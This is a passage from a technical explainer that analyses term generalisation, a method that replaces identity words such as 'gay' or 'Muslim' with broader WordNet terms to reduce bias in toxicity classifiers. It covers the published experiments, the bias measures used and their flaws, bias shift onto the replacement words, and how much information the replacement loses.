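Small details of the program also affect the result. At level 0, "deaf" was replaced with "deaf", so the correction did nothing. Excluding the original word in step 4 would prevent this. Capitalization may explain why "Sikh" was not replaced with itself, since WordNet stores the word with a capital and a lower-case vocabulary would contain only "sikh". The search also returns base forms, so "Muslims are welcome" will become "person are welcome" unless the program restores the plural.

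The outcome can be unpredictable, as the rerun by Garg and colleagues shows. At level 3, Badjatiya and colleagues' program had replaced "muslim" with "cause", but the rerun replaced it with "being". Both words come from the synsets directly above "person", so the two programs reached the same level and chose different words. In the rerun, 21 words shared three replacements. Ten words, including "Muslim", "woman", "terrorist", "child" and "driver", became "being". Five, including "feminist", "liar" and "comedian", became "someone", and six abstract nouns, including "hatred" and "freedom", became "state".

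### Why the replacement must already be in the training text

Badjatiya and colleagues accept only replacements that already occur in the training text, where other comments can dilute a word's association with toxicity. Suppose a program replaced "gay" with "homophile", a rare synonym that appears nowhere else in the comments. All 868 Wikipedia comments containing "gay" would now contain "homophile", and 57.4% of them would still be toxic, so the classifier would learn to associate the new word with toxicity instead.

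How much dilution there is depends on the numbers. Let *n* be the number of comments containing a word and *r* the share of them that are toxic. If a program replaces *w* with *a*, and no comment contains both, the new toxic share for *a* is:

(*n*ᵥ*r*ᵥ + *n*ₐ*r*ₐ) / (*n*ᵥ + *n*ₐ), where ᵥ marks the original word *w*

If "person" already appears in 5,000 comments, 8% of them toxic, adding the 868 comments with "gay" brings the total to 898 toxic comments out of 5,868, or 15.3%. That is still above the overall rate of 9.6%, but far below the 57.4% for "gay" alone. The replacement also has a small drawback for the 5,000 comments that never mentioned gay people, because "person" is now linked to toxicity nearly twice as often as before.

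The vocabulary requirement doesn't guarantee that a replacement will dilute the toxic share, because a single occurrence satisfies it. If the replacement for "gay" appears in one other comment, and that comment is harmless, the toxic share falls only from 57.4% to 57.3%. "Homosexual", the level 0 replacement for "gay", also meets the requirement, but 34.4% of the comments containing it are toxic, so the combined share must be between 34.4% and 57.4%. A stricter requirement would set a minimum number of occurrences and a maximum toxic share.

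A small vocabulary causes a different problem, because the search skips every term that is missing. If neither "disciple" nor "follower" occurs in the training text, "Sikh" becomes "person" at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the generalisation level has no effect. If "person" and its synonyms are missing too, the search ends at a term such as "cause". Badjatiya and colleagues' Twitter collection is at risk of this because it has about a fifth as many training texts as the Wikipedia collection, and tweets are short. The paper also notes the small vocabulary.

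The requirement also checks only a word's spelling, not its meaning. "Follower" probably occurs in a Twitter collection, but there it usually means someone who subscribes to an account. "Cause" is often short for "because", and "being" is usually a form of the verb "be". Such words can dilute an association very well because they appear in all sorts of comments, but after the replacement, the sentence contains no reliable sign that it is about people.

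WordNet is even less useful for most of the words the automatic rules found. It arranges nouns and verbs from specific to general, but it has no entries for pronouns and no broader terms for adjectives. Of the ten words the count rule returned for Twitter, "girl" is the only ordinary noun with a category of people above it. "My" has no sensible broader term, and a spelling corrector is unlikely to find one for "lol".

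### Replacements that don't climb a hierarchy

Badjatiya and colleagues also tried four replacements that do not need WordNet's links. They differ in how much of the original word they keep.

Replacing a word with its part of speech keeps the least information. In the paper's example, "Muhammad set the example for his followers" becomes "NOUN set the example for his followers". The same token can stand for "Sikh", "nerd" and "basement", so this is close to masking, except that nouns, adjectives and verbs get different tokens. Unlike "person", which also appears in ordinary comments, "NOUN" appears only where the program has removed a bias-sensitive word, so its toxic share is the average for all the words it replaces. If those words come mostly from hateful comments, the token will become a sign of hate.

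A named-entity tag keeps a little more information, because it records what kind of thing a name refers to, such as a person, an organisation or a product. The paper's example is "Mohan is a rock star of Hollywood", where neither name should affect the classification. This method suits the username that the classifier had learned to count against a text, but it suits group names less well. spaCy, the software that Badjatiya and colleagues used, has a tag for nationalities and for religious and political groups, so it can tag "Mexican" and "Sikh". But "gay", "deaf" and "women" are ordinary words rather than names, so a named-entity program will normally leave them unchanged.

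The other two replacements rely on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of 100 numbers in this case, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. With the nearest-neighbour method, the program finds the *K* words closest to the original. Each time the original occurs, the program picks at random from those words and the original itself. With four neighbours, a fifth of the comments containing "gay" would keep the word and the rest would get words such as "lesbian" or "homosexual".

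The neighbours of a group name are often the names of related groups rather than broader categories, so this method resembles identity swapping more than term generalisation. Badjatiya and colleagues argue that replacing every instance of a word with the same alternative may not reduce bias at all, whereas a mixture adds variety. But if 57.4% of the original comments are toxic, roughly 57.4% of the comments each neighbour receives will be toxic too. This makes matters worse for a neighbour with a lower toxic share, because the new comments raise it.

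The centroid method uses the average of the neighbours instead of choosing among them. The program determines the word's part of speech, finds similar words with the same part of speech, and averages the embeddings of the closest five, counting the original. Here is an example with two numbers per word instead of 100:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 4 | 1 |
| lesbian | 4 | 3 |
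| homosexual | 5 | 2 |
| bisexual | 3 | 2 |
| straight | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **4** | **2** |

A dummy token with the embedding (4, 2) then replaces "gay". Badjatiya and colleagues describe this as a continuous version of the WordNet method, since it generalises over a region of meaning rather than a branch of a hierarchy. It needs no parent links and works for any word that has an embedding, including "gotta". But the average represents whichever words are nearby, and nobody can read it to check that it means "a person of some sexual orientation". It may also be so close to the original embedding that a classifier can still tell which group the comment named.

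### Rewriting the training text or every comment

A developer can apply the replacements only to the training comments or also to every new comment the classifier receives. The two choices have quite different effects.

If the developer rewrites only the training text, the classifier learns from comments that never contain "gay" but later has to score comments that do. The effect depends on how the classifier represents words. If its vocabulary was built from the rewritten comments, it treats "gay" as unknown and may ignore it. If it starts from ready-made embeddings, it represents "gay" with numbers similar to those for "lesbian", so "gay" can get a high score if "lesbian" is still in the training text and appears mostly in toxic comments. A pretrained language model has already learned a good deal about the word from other text, and fine-tuning on rewritten comments does not erase that.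 The training does not teach any of these classifiers how to treat harmless comments about gay people.

Rewriting new comments as well gives a firmer guarantee, because the classifier must give the same score to any two comments that become identical. When "gay" and "straight" both become "person", "I am a gay man" and "I am a straight man" cannot get different scores. But the guarantee covers only words that share a replacement, and "Sikh" and "Muslim" do not share one at any level from 0 to 3. Words the developer has not chosen for replacement stay unchanged.

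This option also requires more upkeep. The website has to run the same replacement program on every comment, with the same edition of WordNet and the same vocabulary as in training. The simplest way to ensure this is to save a table of words and their replacements. The nearest-neighbour method makes random choices, so the same comment could get a different score each time someone posts it, unless the program fixes its choice in advance.

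A third possibility is to leave the classifier unchanged and rewrite only the new comments. People who use a commercial service and cannot retrain it can use only this form of the method. The prediction rule can find the words to replace, because it needs only the service's scores. The result depends on what the service has already learned about the replacement word.

Badjatiya and colleagues do not say outright which option they used. They write throughout of correcting the training data, and Garg and colleagues understand the method this way, adding that the bias measurements used the original words. But one remark suggests that Badjatiya and colleagues may have replaced words in the test too. They say one of the bias scores is not zero because their software had tagged "gay" as an adjective. That tag would hardly matter if the classifier had received "gay" itself, but it would matter if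 the program had also replaced the word in the test, since "gay" would then become a different token from the nouns.

How to interpret the results depends on whether the program rewrote the test words. If it did, a low bias score for "gay" is a score for its replacement, and words that share a replacement will automatically get the same score. If it did not, the score measures how the classifier treats a word that was missing from its training comments, which may reveal little about how it would treat the same word in a full sentence.

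## Measured effects on bias and accuracy

Most of the figures on how well term generalisation works come from one set of experiments, which Badjatiya and colleagues published in 2019. They used a convolutional neural network, which classifies text by detecting patterns in short runs of words, and got similar results with logistic regression, another kind of neural network and a combination of classifiers. The convolutional network started with ready-made word embeddings but was otherwise trained only on the labelled comments. Such networks were common at the time, but developers have since largely moved to transformers, which process whole passages and are first trained on vast amounts of other text. The results may therefore not carry over to current classifiers.

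The final tests used 31,866 Wikipedia comments and 2,450 of the 24,783 tweets, all kept out of the training data. To measure bias, the experiments also used about 77,000 artificial sentences from Dixon and colleagues, who inserted each of 50 identity terms into the same templates. Half the sentences are harmless, such as "I am a deaf person, ask me anything", and half are toxic, such as "I hate all" followed by the name of a group. Because every term appears in the same sentences, any difference between two terms' results must come from the terms.

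All the results are averages over ten training runs. The paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so small differences are hard to interpret.

### Measuring bias with template sentences

One of the two bias measures is the pinned AUC equality difference, which Dixon and colleagues introduced. For each identity term *w*, it takes the template sentences containing *w*, adds an equal number of other sentences, and computes the AUC for the two groups together. This AUC falls if harmless sentences containing *w* score higher than toxic sentences about other groups. The measure then compares each term's AUC with the AUC for the whole template set:

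pinned AUC equality difference = Σ |AUC − AUC(*w*)|, summed over all terms *w*

If the overall AUC is 0.90 and three terms have AUCs of 0.80, 0.91 and 0.95, the differences are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.05, which add up to 0.16. The measure counts any difference from the overall AUC as bias, so the term with an AUC of 0.95 adds to the total even though the classifier does better on it than it does overall.

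Pinned AUC works only if every term has the same share of toxic sentences. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, demonstrated this with an early version of Perspective API's classifier. They deleted half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay", and the AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed. The bias shows up when the classifier ranks harmless sentences containing "gay" against toxic sentences from the general sample, and the deletion reduced such pairs from 25% of the comparisons in the balanced set to about 17%.

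Badjatiya and colleagues used balanced templates, so their figures don't have this problem. Real comments are rarely balanced, which is one reason Borkan and colleagues recommend reporting each kind of comparison separately.

### Measuring bias with single words

Building templates for every suspect word is a lot of work, so Badjatiya and colleagues also proposed a measure called pinned bias. Like the prediction rule, it scores each word *w* alone. It measures how far the predicted probability of hate, p(hateful | *w*), lies from a reference value φ. It then averages these distances over a list of words *T*:

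pinned bias = (1/|*T*|) × Σ |p(hateful | *w*) − φ|

The paper uses three reference values:

- **Mean pinned bias** sets φ to the average score of all the words on the list, so it measures how much the words differ from one another.
- **Symmetric pinned bias** sets φ to 0.5, so it penalises a score of 0.3 as much as a score of 0.7.
- **Asymmetric pinned bias** sets φ to 0.5 or the word's own score, whichever is lower. It therefore counts only the amount by which a score exceeds 0.5.

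Here is the calculation for four words with invented scores, whose average is 0.55:

| Word | Score | Distance from 0.55 | Distance from 0.5 | Amount above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Muslim | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sikh | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Christian | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0 |
| **Pinned bias** | | **0.175** (mean) | **0.185** (symmetric) | **0.118** (asymmetric) |

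Badjatiya and colleagues rely mainly on the asymmetric version, because they consider it worse for a classifier to lean towards "hateful" than towards "neutral".

### The results

The next table gives the pinned AUC equality difference for the templates and the asymmetric pinned bias for everything else. Lower is better on both measures. The columns "hand-made", "count" and "prediction" refer to the three ways of choosing the words. Each column tests different words, so figures are comparable only within a column.

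| Correction | Templates | Wikipedia, hand-made | Wikipedia, count | Wikipedia, prediction | Twitter, count | Twitter, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.785 | 0.0144 | 0.0666 | 0.0505 | 0.437 | 0.255 |
| WordNet level 0 | 2.781 | 0.0121 | 0.0435 | 0.0283 | 0.291 | 0.202 |
| WordNet level 1 | 2.530 | 0.0133 | 0.0529 | 0.0002 | 0.295 | 0.202 |
| WordNet level 2 | 1.634 | 0.0110 | 0.0550 | 0.0037 | 0.287 | 0.178 |
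| WordNet level 3 | 2.068 | 0.0098 | 0.0326 | 0.0121 | 0.326 | 0.179 |
| WordNet level 4 | 2.390 | 0.0097 | 0.0393 | 0.0123 | 0.383 | 0.193 |
| WordNet level 5 | 1.992 | 0.0057 | 0.0468 | 0.0060 | 0.387 | 0.184 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 1.053 | 0.0020 | 0.0481 | 0.0000 | 0.090 | 0.111 |
| Named-entity tags | 2.893 | 0.0137 | 0.0421 | 0.0304 | 0.454 | 0.175 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.480 | 0.0023 | 0.0431 | 0.0035 | 0.325 | 0.237 |
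| Averaged embeddings | 0.629 | 0.0000 | 0.0535 | 0.0000 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Added neutral examples | 1.699 | 0.0058 | – | – | – | – |

Every WordNet result is lower than the uncorrected result, although the difference on the templates is negligible at level 0. The best WordNet result on the templates, at level 2, is 41% lower than the uncorrected result.

Dixon and colleagues' correction, which adds 3,465 neutral examples to the training data, lowers the template figure by 39%. On the hand-made list, it scores 0.0058, nearly the same as the best WordNet level (0.0057). Dixon and colleagues reported a similar reduction of 36% in their own experiments, from 6.37 to 4.07. Their totals are much larger, probably because they add up all ten runs. Their total for differences in false positive rates is 74.13, which about 50 terms could not produce in a single run.

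Averaged embeddings have the lowest figure in four of the six columns and tie for the lowest in another. They do much worse on the Wikipedia words chosen by count, where five of the six WordNet levels have lower figures.

The next table shows each classifier's ROC-AUC, which measures how well it separates hateful from neutral texts. The first column covers the template sentences, and the others cover real comments or tweets.

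| Correction | Templates | Wikipedia, hand-made | Wikipedia, count | Wikipedia, prediction | Twitter, count | Twitter, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.958 |
| WordNet level 0 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| WordNet level 1 | 0.949 | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| WordNet level 2 | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
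| WordNet level 3 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.963 | 0.961 |
| WordNet level 4 | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.956 |
| WordNet level 5 | 0.954 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.958 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| Named-entity tags | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.961 |
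| Averaged embeddings | 0.971 | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Added neutral examples | 0.957 | 0.958 | – | – | – | – |

The uncorrected results show roughly how much accuracy varies by chance. Without a correction, the choice of word list should not affect accuracy, yet the three Wikipedia figures are 0.957, 0.952 and 0.956. A difference of 0.005 can therefore easily be due to chance, even after averaging.

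With the hand-made list, accuracy on Wikipedia falls from 0.957 to 0.948 at level 5. This may be a real effect of using very vague words, since accuracy never rises from one level to the next, although the other two lists show no comparable loss at level 5. The only clear and consistent loss on Wikipedia comes from the nearest-neighbour method, which lowers accuracy by about 0.02 with every list.

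These figures could still hide a serious loss of accuracy on comments that name groups. According to Dixon and colleagues, the word "gay" appears in about 0.5% of the Wikipedia comments, which would be roughly 160 of the 31,866 test comments. Even if a classifier got much worse at judging those 160, the overall AUC would hardly change.

### Does bias fall as the words become more general?

Badjatiya and colleagues conclude that bias falls in proportion to how far a replacement generalises, but only their results for the hand-made list come close to supporting this. For that list, asymmetric pinned bias falls from 0.0121 at level 0 to 0.0057 at level 5, with one small rise along the way. On the templates, the figure falls to 1.634 at level 2, climbs to 2.390 at level 4 and then falls again. For the Wikipedia words chosen by prediction, it is close to zero at level 1 and 60 times as high at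 level 3.

The results for the Twitter words chosen by count are the opposite of what the claim predicts. Pinned bias falls from 0.437 to 0.291 at level 0, reaches its lowest point of 0.287 at level 2, and rises to 0.387 by level 5. A few words may account for most of this pattern, because WordNet has no sensible broader term for most of the ten words on the printed list.

There is also little reason to expect bias to fall in proportion to how broad the replacement word is. The association with hate weakens most when the new word is common and appears mostly in harmless comments, but a broader word can easily be less common than the name it replaces and have a smaller share of harmless uses.

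The other two versions of pinned bias are less favourable to the method:

| Word list | Mean, no correction | Mean, levels 0–5 | Symmetric, no correction | Symmetric, levels 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, hand-made | 0.081 | 0.065–0.077 | 0.122 | 0.108–0.120 |
| Wikipedia, count | 0.142 | 0.130–0.182 | 0.147 | 0.157–0.234 |
| Wikipedia, prediction | 0.183 | 0.119–0.184 | 0.210 | 0.260–0.348 |
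| Twitter, count | 0.017 | 0.081–0.224 | 0.437 | 0.302–0.391 |
| Twitter, prediction | 0.085 | 0.109–0.159 | 0.255 | 0.189–0.212 |

Of the three measures, mean pinned bias comes closest to capturing unintended bias as a difference between groups. By this measure, 17 of the 30 WordNet results are worse than no correction. For example, the Twitter words chosen by count all score close to 0.94 without a correction, so mean pinned bias is only 0.017. At level 0, their average score falls to about 0.77, but mean pinned bias rises to 0.224 because the differences between them grow. The differences probably grow because the program found replacements for some words but not others.

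For the hand-made list of identity terms, generalising at any of the six levels lowers all three versions of pinned bias. This is the paper's best evidence that term generalisation reduces bias against groups, but the improvement is modest. At level 5, mean pinned bias is 19% lower than without a correction, and the average score of the words falls only from 0.407 to 0.403.

### Problems with the measures

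The template sentences and the single words sometimes give opposite results. With the hand-made list, the nearest-neighbour method cuts asymmetric pinned bias by 84%, from 0.0144 to 0.0023, but raises the figure for the template sentences by 25%. The best WordNet level is 5 by one measure and 2 by the other.

Badjatiya and colleagues take the low starting value of 0.0144 to mean that the classifier is not biased against the words on the hand-made list. A safer conclusion is that testing single words detects little of the bias. Dixon and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia comments and found clear bias against several of those words in full sentences built from templates. Their result deserves more weight because people usually post sentences rather than single words.

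The templates are an imperfect test of bias because the pinned AUC equality difference partly reflects how well a classifier handles the templates in general. Ranking the twelve corrections by template AUC gives almost the same order as ranking them by this difference. When the overall AUC is close to 1, the AUCs for individual terms usually have less room to differ. The toxic templates also contain obvious words such as "hate" and "disgusting", which a classifier can detect regardless of the target.

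Using 0.5 as the ideal score causes a more basic problem. Only 9.6% of the Wikipedia test comments are toxic, so a classifier that learned nothing from a word should give it a score of about 0.096. If it gave every word that score, mean and asymmetric pinned bias would both be 0, but symmetric pinned bias would be 0.404. That is worse than any symmetric result reported for Wikipedia, even though the classifier would treat all the words alike.

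Part-of-speech tags lower asymmetric pinned bias to zero for the Wikipedia words chosen by prediction, but raise symmetric pinned bias from 0.210 to 0.366. The two figures imply an average score of about 0.13, which is close to the real share of toxic comments.

In the Twitter dataset, more than four in five tweets are labeled hateful. A classifier that ignored its input would score every word above 0.8, so its symmetric and asymmetric pinned bias would both exceed 0.3. By that standard, the pinned bias of 0.291 at level 0 is about as low as it should be, and the averaged embeddings' score of zero is too low. A better reference value would be the share of hateful texts in the dataset.

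The program can also produce a score of zero automatically by rewriting the test words. If all four words in the worked example became "person", and "person" scored 0.12, mean and asymmetric pinned bias would both be zero. They would still be zero if the classifier had become more likely to flag comments about people in general.

Something like this probably happened with the averaged embeddings. Their mean pinned bias is 0.0000 for both the hand-made list and the Twitter words chosen by count, so all the words on each list must have received practically the same score in all ten runs. Different embeddings would have produced at least small differences in the scores. Most likely, every word reached the network as the same token, either because the program replaced them all with one dummy token or because the network no longer had any of them in its vocabulary.

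The WordNet results on the templates, however, suggest that the templates kept the original words. If the program had also rewritten the templates, the few vague replacements at levels 4 and 5 would have made most of the sentences nearly identical, and the differences between terms should have been small, but the figures are 2.390 and 1.992.

The prediction rule adds some circularity because it selects words for their high one-word scores, and pinned bias is calculated from those same scores. Badjatiya and colleagues argue that their automatic lists are better than the hand-made one because the words on them have higher asymmetric pinned bias. For the prediction rule, the selection method nearly guarantees this result.

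The results are also difficult to compare with those for other corrections. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, found little agreement on how to measure bias. They list five kinds of measure and cite only Badjatiya and colleagues for pinned bias.

### Does the bias move to the replacement?

Badjatiya and colleagues don't report how the classifier treats the replacement words, which may take on the original words' association with hate. Garg and colleagues call this transfer "bias shift" and tested for it in an appendix to the 2023 version of their survey.

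They trained BERTweet, a transformer that had already learned from a large number of tweets, on a collection of racist, sexist and other tweets. They trained it once on the original tweets and once after their level 3 rerun had turned 21 words into "being", "someone" or "state". They then measured pinned bias for both sets of words:

| Words tested | Trained on original tweets | Trained after replacement |
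|---|---|---|
| 21 original words | 0.027 | 0 |
| 3 replacements | 0.002 | 0.016 |

Pinned bias disappears for the original words but becomes eight times as high for their replacements. Garg and colleagues conclude that the bias moves to the new words, and they expect this to happen with the other knowledge-based replacements too. They also warn of false positives, because words such as "being" are more likely to appear in harmless comments.

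The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. A result of exactly zero makes sense only for the asymmetric version of pinned bias, where it means that none of the 21 words scores above 0.5. Multiplying each average by the number of words gives a total excess above 0.5 of about 0.57 for the original words and 0.006 for the replacements before the substitution. Afterwards, the totals are 0 and about 0.05, so less than a tenth of the original excess reappears in the replacements. If one word accounts for all of it, that word scores about 0.55.

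"Being" is a very common word, so even a slight increase in its influence could affect many more comments than a large bias against a rare name. Single-word scores can't measure this effect. A proper test would compare harmless comments that originally contained "being" or "someone" with other harmless comments, and check whether the classifier flags more of the first group after the replacement.

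The dataset is another reason for caution. Garg and colleagues note elsewhere in their survey that two people wrote more than 70% of the dataset's sexist tweets and one person wrote about 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising their writing styles. Many of the 21 words also don't name a social group, so the result isn't specific to group names.

Garg and colleagues suggest adding more neutral examples after the replacement, but they did not test this. Newly collected tweets containing "muslim" may often be toxic, so adding them without checking could make the bias worse. Tweets containing "being" are much less likely to be toxic, so a developer could add them with less risk.

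### Tests on later models

An appendix to the survey reproduces earlier corrections for racial and gender bias. It doesn't cover term generalisation, but its results show how much a correction can depend on the dataset. One method trains a simple model to pick up the biased patterns, so that a stronger model trained alongside it will rely on other evidence. On one large Twitter dataset, this lowered the false positive rate for tweets in language associated with Black users from 11.5% to 7.5%. On the Twitter collection that Badjatiya and colleagues used, it raised the rate from 0.9% to 30.8%.

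Other results in the appendix show why a bias correction should be compared with a trivial baseline. Keeping only selected training examples lowered the false positive rate for the same kind of tweets from 11.5% to 5.8%, but keeping a random selection also lowered it to 5.8%. The equivalent check for the 2019 experiments would be to replace the chosen words with random common words. If that reduced bias as much as using WordNet did, the WordNet hierarchy would not be contributing anything.

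The closest test on a newer type of classifier is in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). They took a toxicity classifier built on a pretrained language model and looked for words that wrongly raise its scores and are unusually common in tweets from particular countries. They then tried to correct the classifier by deleting or replacing those words in the training data. Both methods increased bias on all but one measure. The retrained classifier remained biased against words that no longer appeared in its training data.

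The result from Ghosh and colleagues seems to contradict the BERTweet experiment, in which pinned bias for the original words fell to zero. The results may differ because Ghosh and colleagues tested the words in sentences, while Garg and colleagues tested them alone. The result from Ghosh and colleagues is consistent with the expectation that a pretrained model keeps what it learned about a word from other text. It is evidence against rewriting only the training data, but not against rewriting new comments as well.

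No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of WordNet levels on a transformer. In 2025, *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* noted that researchers had not yet tried relatively simple corrections on transformer-based hate speech classifiers. Its experiments use adversarial correction, which changes a model's internal representation but not the input words. The BERTweet experiment is the closest to a replication, but it covers only level 3.

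## What the replacement removes and what information it loses

Term generalisation withholds information from the classifier. Badjatiya and colleagues argue that a classifier should be able to classify a comment without information about the religion, gender or age of the people in it. Their example, "That Indian guy is an idiot and he owns a Ferrari", becomes a sentence about a guy of some nationality who owns some car. The insult remains, so the classifier can still detect the abuse, but in other comments the replaced word is what made the comment abusive.

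### What merging terms guarantees

Suppose a rule *g* replaces "Muslim", "Christian" and "Buddhist" with the same phrase, "member of a religious group". Each comment consists of a group term *t* and a context *c*, meaning all the other words. A classifier *f* that receives only rewritten text gives the comment the score *f*(*c*, *g*(*t*)). For any two terms *t*₁ and *t*₂:

if *g*(*t*₁) = *g*(*t*₂), then *f*(*c*, *g*(*t*₁)) = *f*(*c*, *g*(*t*₂))

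In words, comments that become identical get the same score, however badly trained the classifier is.

The guarantee ends at the edge of the category, and it does not cover terms missing from the developer's list. Garg, Perot and colleagues give an example with masking, the extreme case of merging. They deliberately left "Christian" off the list:

| Sentence | Score without a correction | Score with masking |
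|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The four listed terms now get the same score, but for three of them it is higher than before. The masking token scores 0.54 even on its own. The difference between "Jewish" and "Christian" has also grown, from 0.24 to 0.45, because only one of them was on the list.

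### An invented example

Here are 500 invented comments, each of which names one religious group:

| Term | Comments | Toxic | Toxic share before merging | Toxic share after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 100 | 60 | 60% | 25% |
| Christian | 300 | 60 | 20% | 25% |
| Buddhist | 100 | 5 | 5% | 25% |
| **Total** | **500** | **125** | **25%** | **25%** |

Once the three terms share a replacement, the classifier can learn only their average toxic share, 25%. That is much lower than the original share for comments about Muslims, somewhat higher for comments about Christians, and five times as high for comments about Buddhists.

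If 10% of all comments in the collection are toxic, the merged phrase still counts as evidence of toxicity, because it triples the odds that a comment is toxic. Those odds are 1 to 9 overall and 1 to 3 for comments with the phrase. Before the replacement, "Buddhist" lowered the odds by about half.

Suppose a classifier uses only the group term and flags a comment when toxicity is more likely than not. Before merging, it flags all 100 comments about Muslims, 40 of them wrongly, and misses the 65 toxic comments about the other groups. After merging, it flags nothing and misses all 125 toxic comments. Total mistakes rise from 105 to 125, but no harmless comment about Muslims is flagged. A real classifier also uses the rest of the comment, so losing the term has a smaller effect.

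Information theory gives a way to measure what the classifier has lost. It measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. If the probability of toxicity is *p*, the uncertainty about the label is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For the 500 comments together, *H*(0.25) is 0.81 bits. Someone who knows the original term is less uncertain, by an amount that depends on the term. Weighting each term by its share of the comments gives the average:

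0.2 × *H*(0.60) + 0.6 × *H*(0.20) + 0.2 × *H*(0.05) ≈ 0.68 bits

The difference, about 0.13 bits, is the information the term gave about the label within these comments. After merging, the term gives none. Merging can never increase this information, and it leaves the amount unchanged only if the merged terms already had the same toxic share. The only information lost is therefore the differences between groups that the classifier would otherwise have learned.

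Whether this loss matters depends on the classifier's purpose. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should give any information about the label on its own. Even "amazing" should not settle whether a film review is positive, because the sentence might be sarcastic. By this standard, the lost 0.13 bits were never legitimate evidence. But they accept that using such a correlation helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, which is closer to what a moderation service wants.

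Their work also suggests a disadvantage of merging. They test whether a word's link to a label could be due to chance, which depends on both the word's frequency and the strength of the link. In the example, 5 toxic comments out of 100 is not clearly different from the overall rate of 10%, but 125 out of 500 certainly is. Merging therefore replaces "Buddhist", which had no reliable link to toxicity, with a phrase that has a very reliable one. Models do use such links. On one dataset, words with strong statistical evidence of a link raised the model's probability for the matching label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words without it. On another, the difference was only about 2 points.

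### How much meaning a broader word removes

The 0.13 bits concern only the label. A measure from text anonymisation is useful for estimating how much of the comment's meaning is lost. People who anonymise court records or medical notes also replace specific words with broader ones, such as "AIDS" with "disease". *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) explains that this keeps the text readable and true, whereas blacking out a word removes its meaning and an unrelated substitute can mislead. Replacing "broken arm" with "bird flu" would be misleading in this way, and so is WordNet's replacement of "straight" with "homosexual".

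The measure is called information content. Resnik, in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, proposed it as an alternative to counting the links between two concepts in a hierarchy. For a term *t*, it is:

IC(*t*) = −log₂ *p*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that a mention falls under the term *t*, counting mentions of everything below it in the hierarchy. A mention of a Muslim also counts as a mention of a religious group and of a person. A broader term is therefore at least as probable as any term below it, and has no more information content.

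Suppose the 500 comments come from a collection with 8,000 mentions of people, which makes "person" the top of the hierarchy:

| Term | Mentions it covers | Information content | Lost if it becomes "religious group" | Lost if it becomes "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 8,000 | 0 bits | – | – |
| religious group | 500 | 4.0 bits | – | 4.0 bits |
| Christian | 300 | 4.7 bits | 0.7 bits | 4.7 bits |
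| Muslim | 100 | 6.3 bits | 2.3 bits | 6.3 bits |
| Buddhist | 100 | 6.3 bits | 2.3 bits | 6.3 bits |

*C-sanitized* (Sánchez and Batet, 2014) uses the information content of the replacement to measure how much meaning the text retains. By this measure, replacing "Muslim" with "religious group" keeps 4.0 of 6.3 bits, or 63%, while replacing "Christian" keeps 84%. The same replacement removes about three times as much information about the smaller groups as about Christians, because a reader who sees "religious group" can guess "Christian" and be right 60% of the time.

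This could help with WordNet's uneven depths, because a developer could set a limit in bits and let the program climb the hierarchy until each replacement meets it, however many steps that takes. Badjatiya and colleagues judge the level of generalisation by eye. They say that tags such as PERSON or ORGANIZATION generalise "too much", and they like WordNet partly because the developer can adjust the level.

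Information content doesn't measure whether a particular comment needed the detail. Replacing "Muslim" loses 2.3 bits both in "That Muslim is an idiot", where the religion is irrelevant to whether the comment is abusive, and in a comment that repeats a stereotype about Muslims, where the religion may be essential. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) concludes something similar about removing private details from the text people send to language models, which is that how useful a detail is depends heavily on the context.

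### What still gives the group away

A comment can still reveal a group after the group's name is replaced. "A person was on the way home from the mosque" makes the religion fairly obvious. Garg, Perot and colleagues use the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", which remain different after the names are replaced. First names, cities, festivals, foods, clothing and pronouns can also reveal the group. WordNet does not contain pronouns, so "a woman said she was leaving" becomes "a person said she was leaving".

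Sánchez and Batet measure such clues with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(group; word) = log₂ [*p*(group, word) / (*p*(group) × *p*(word))]

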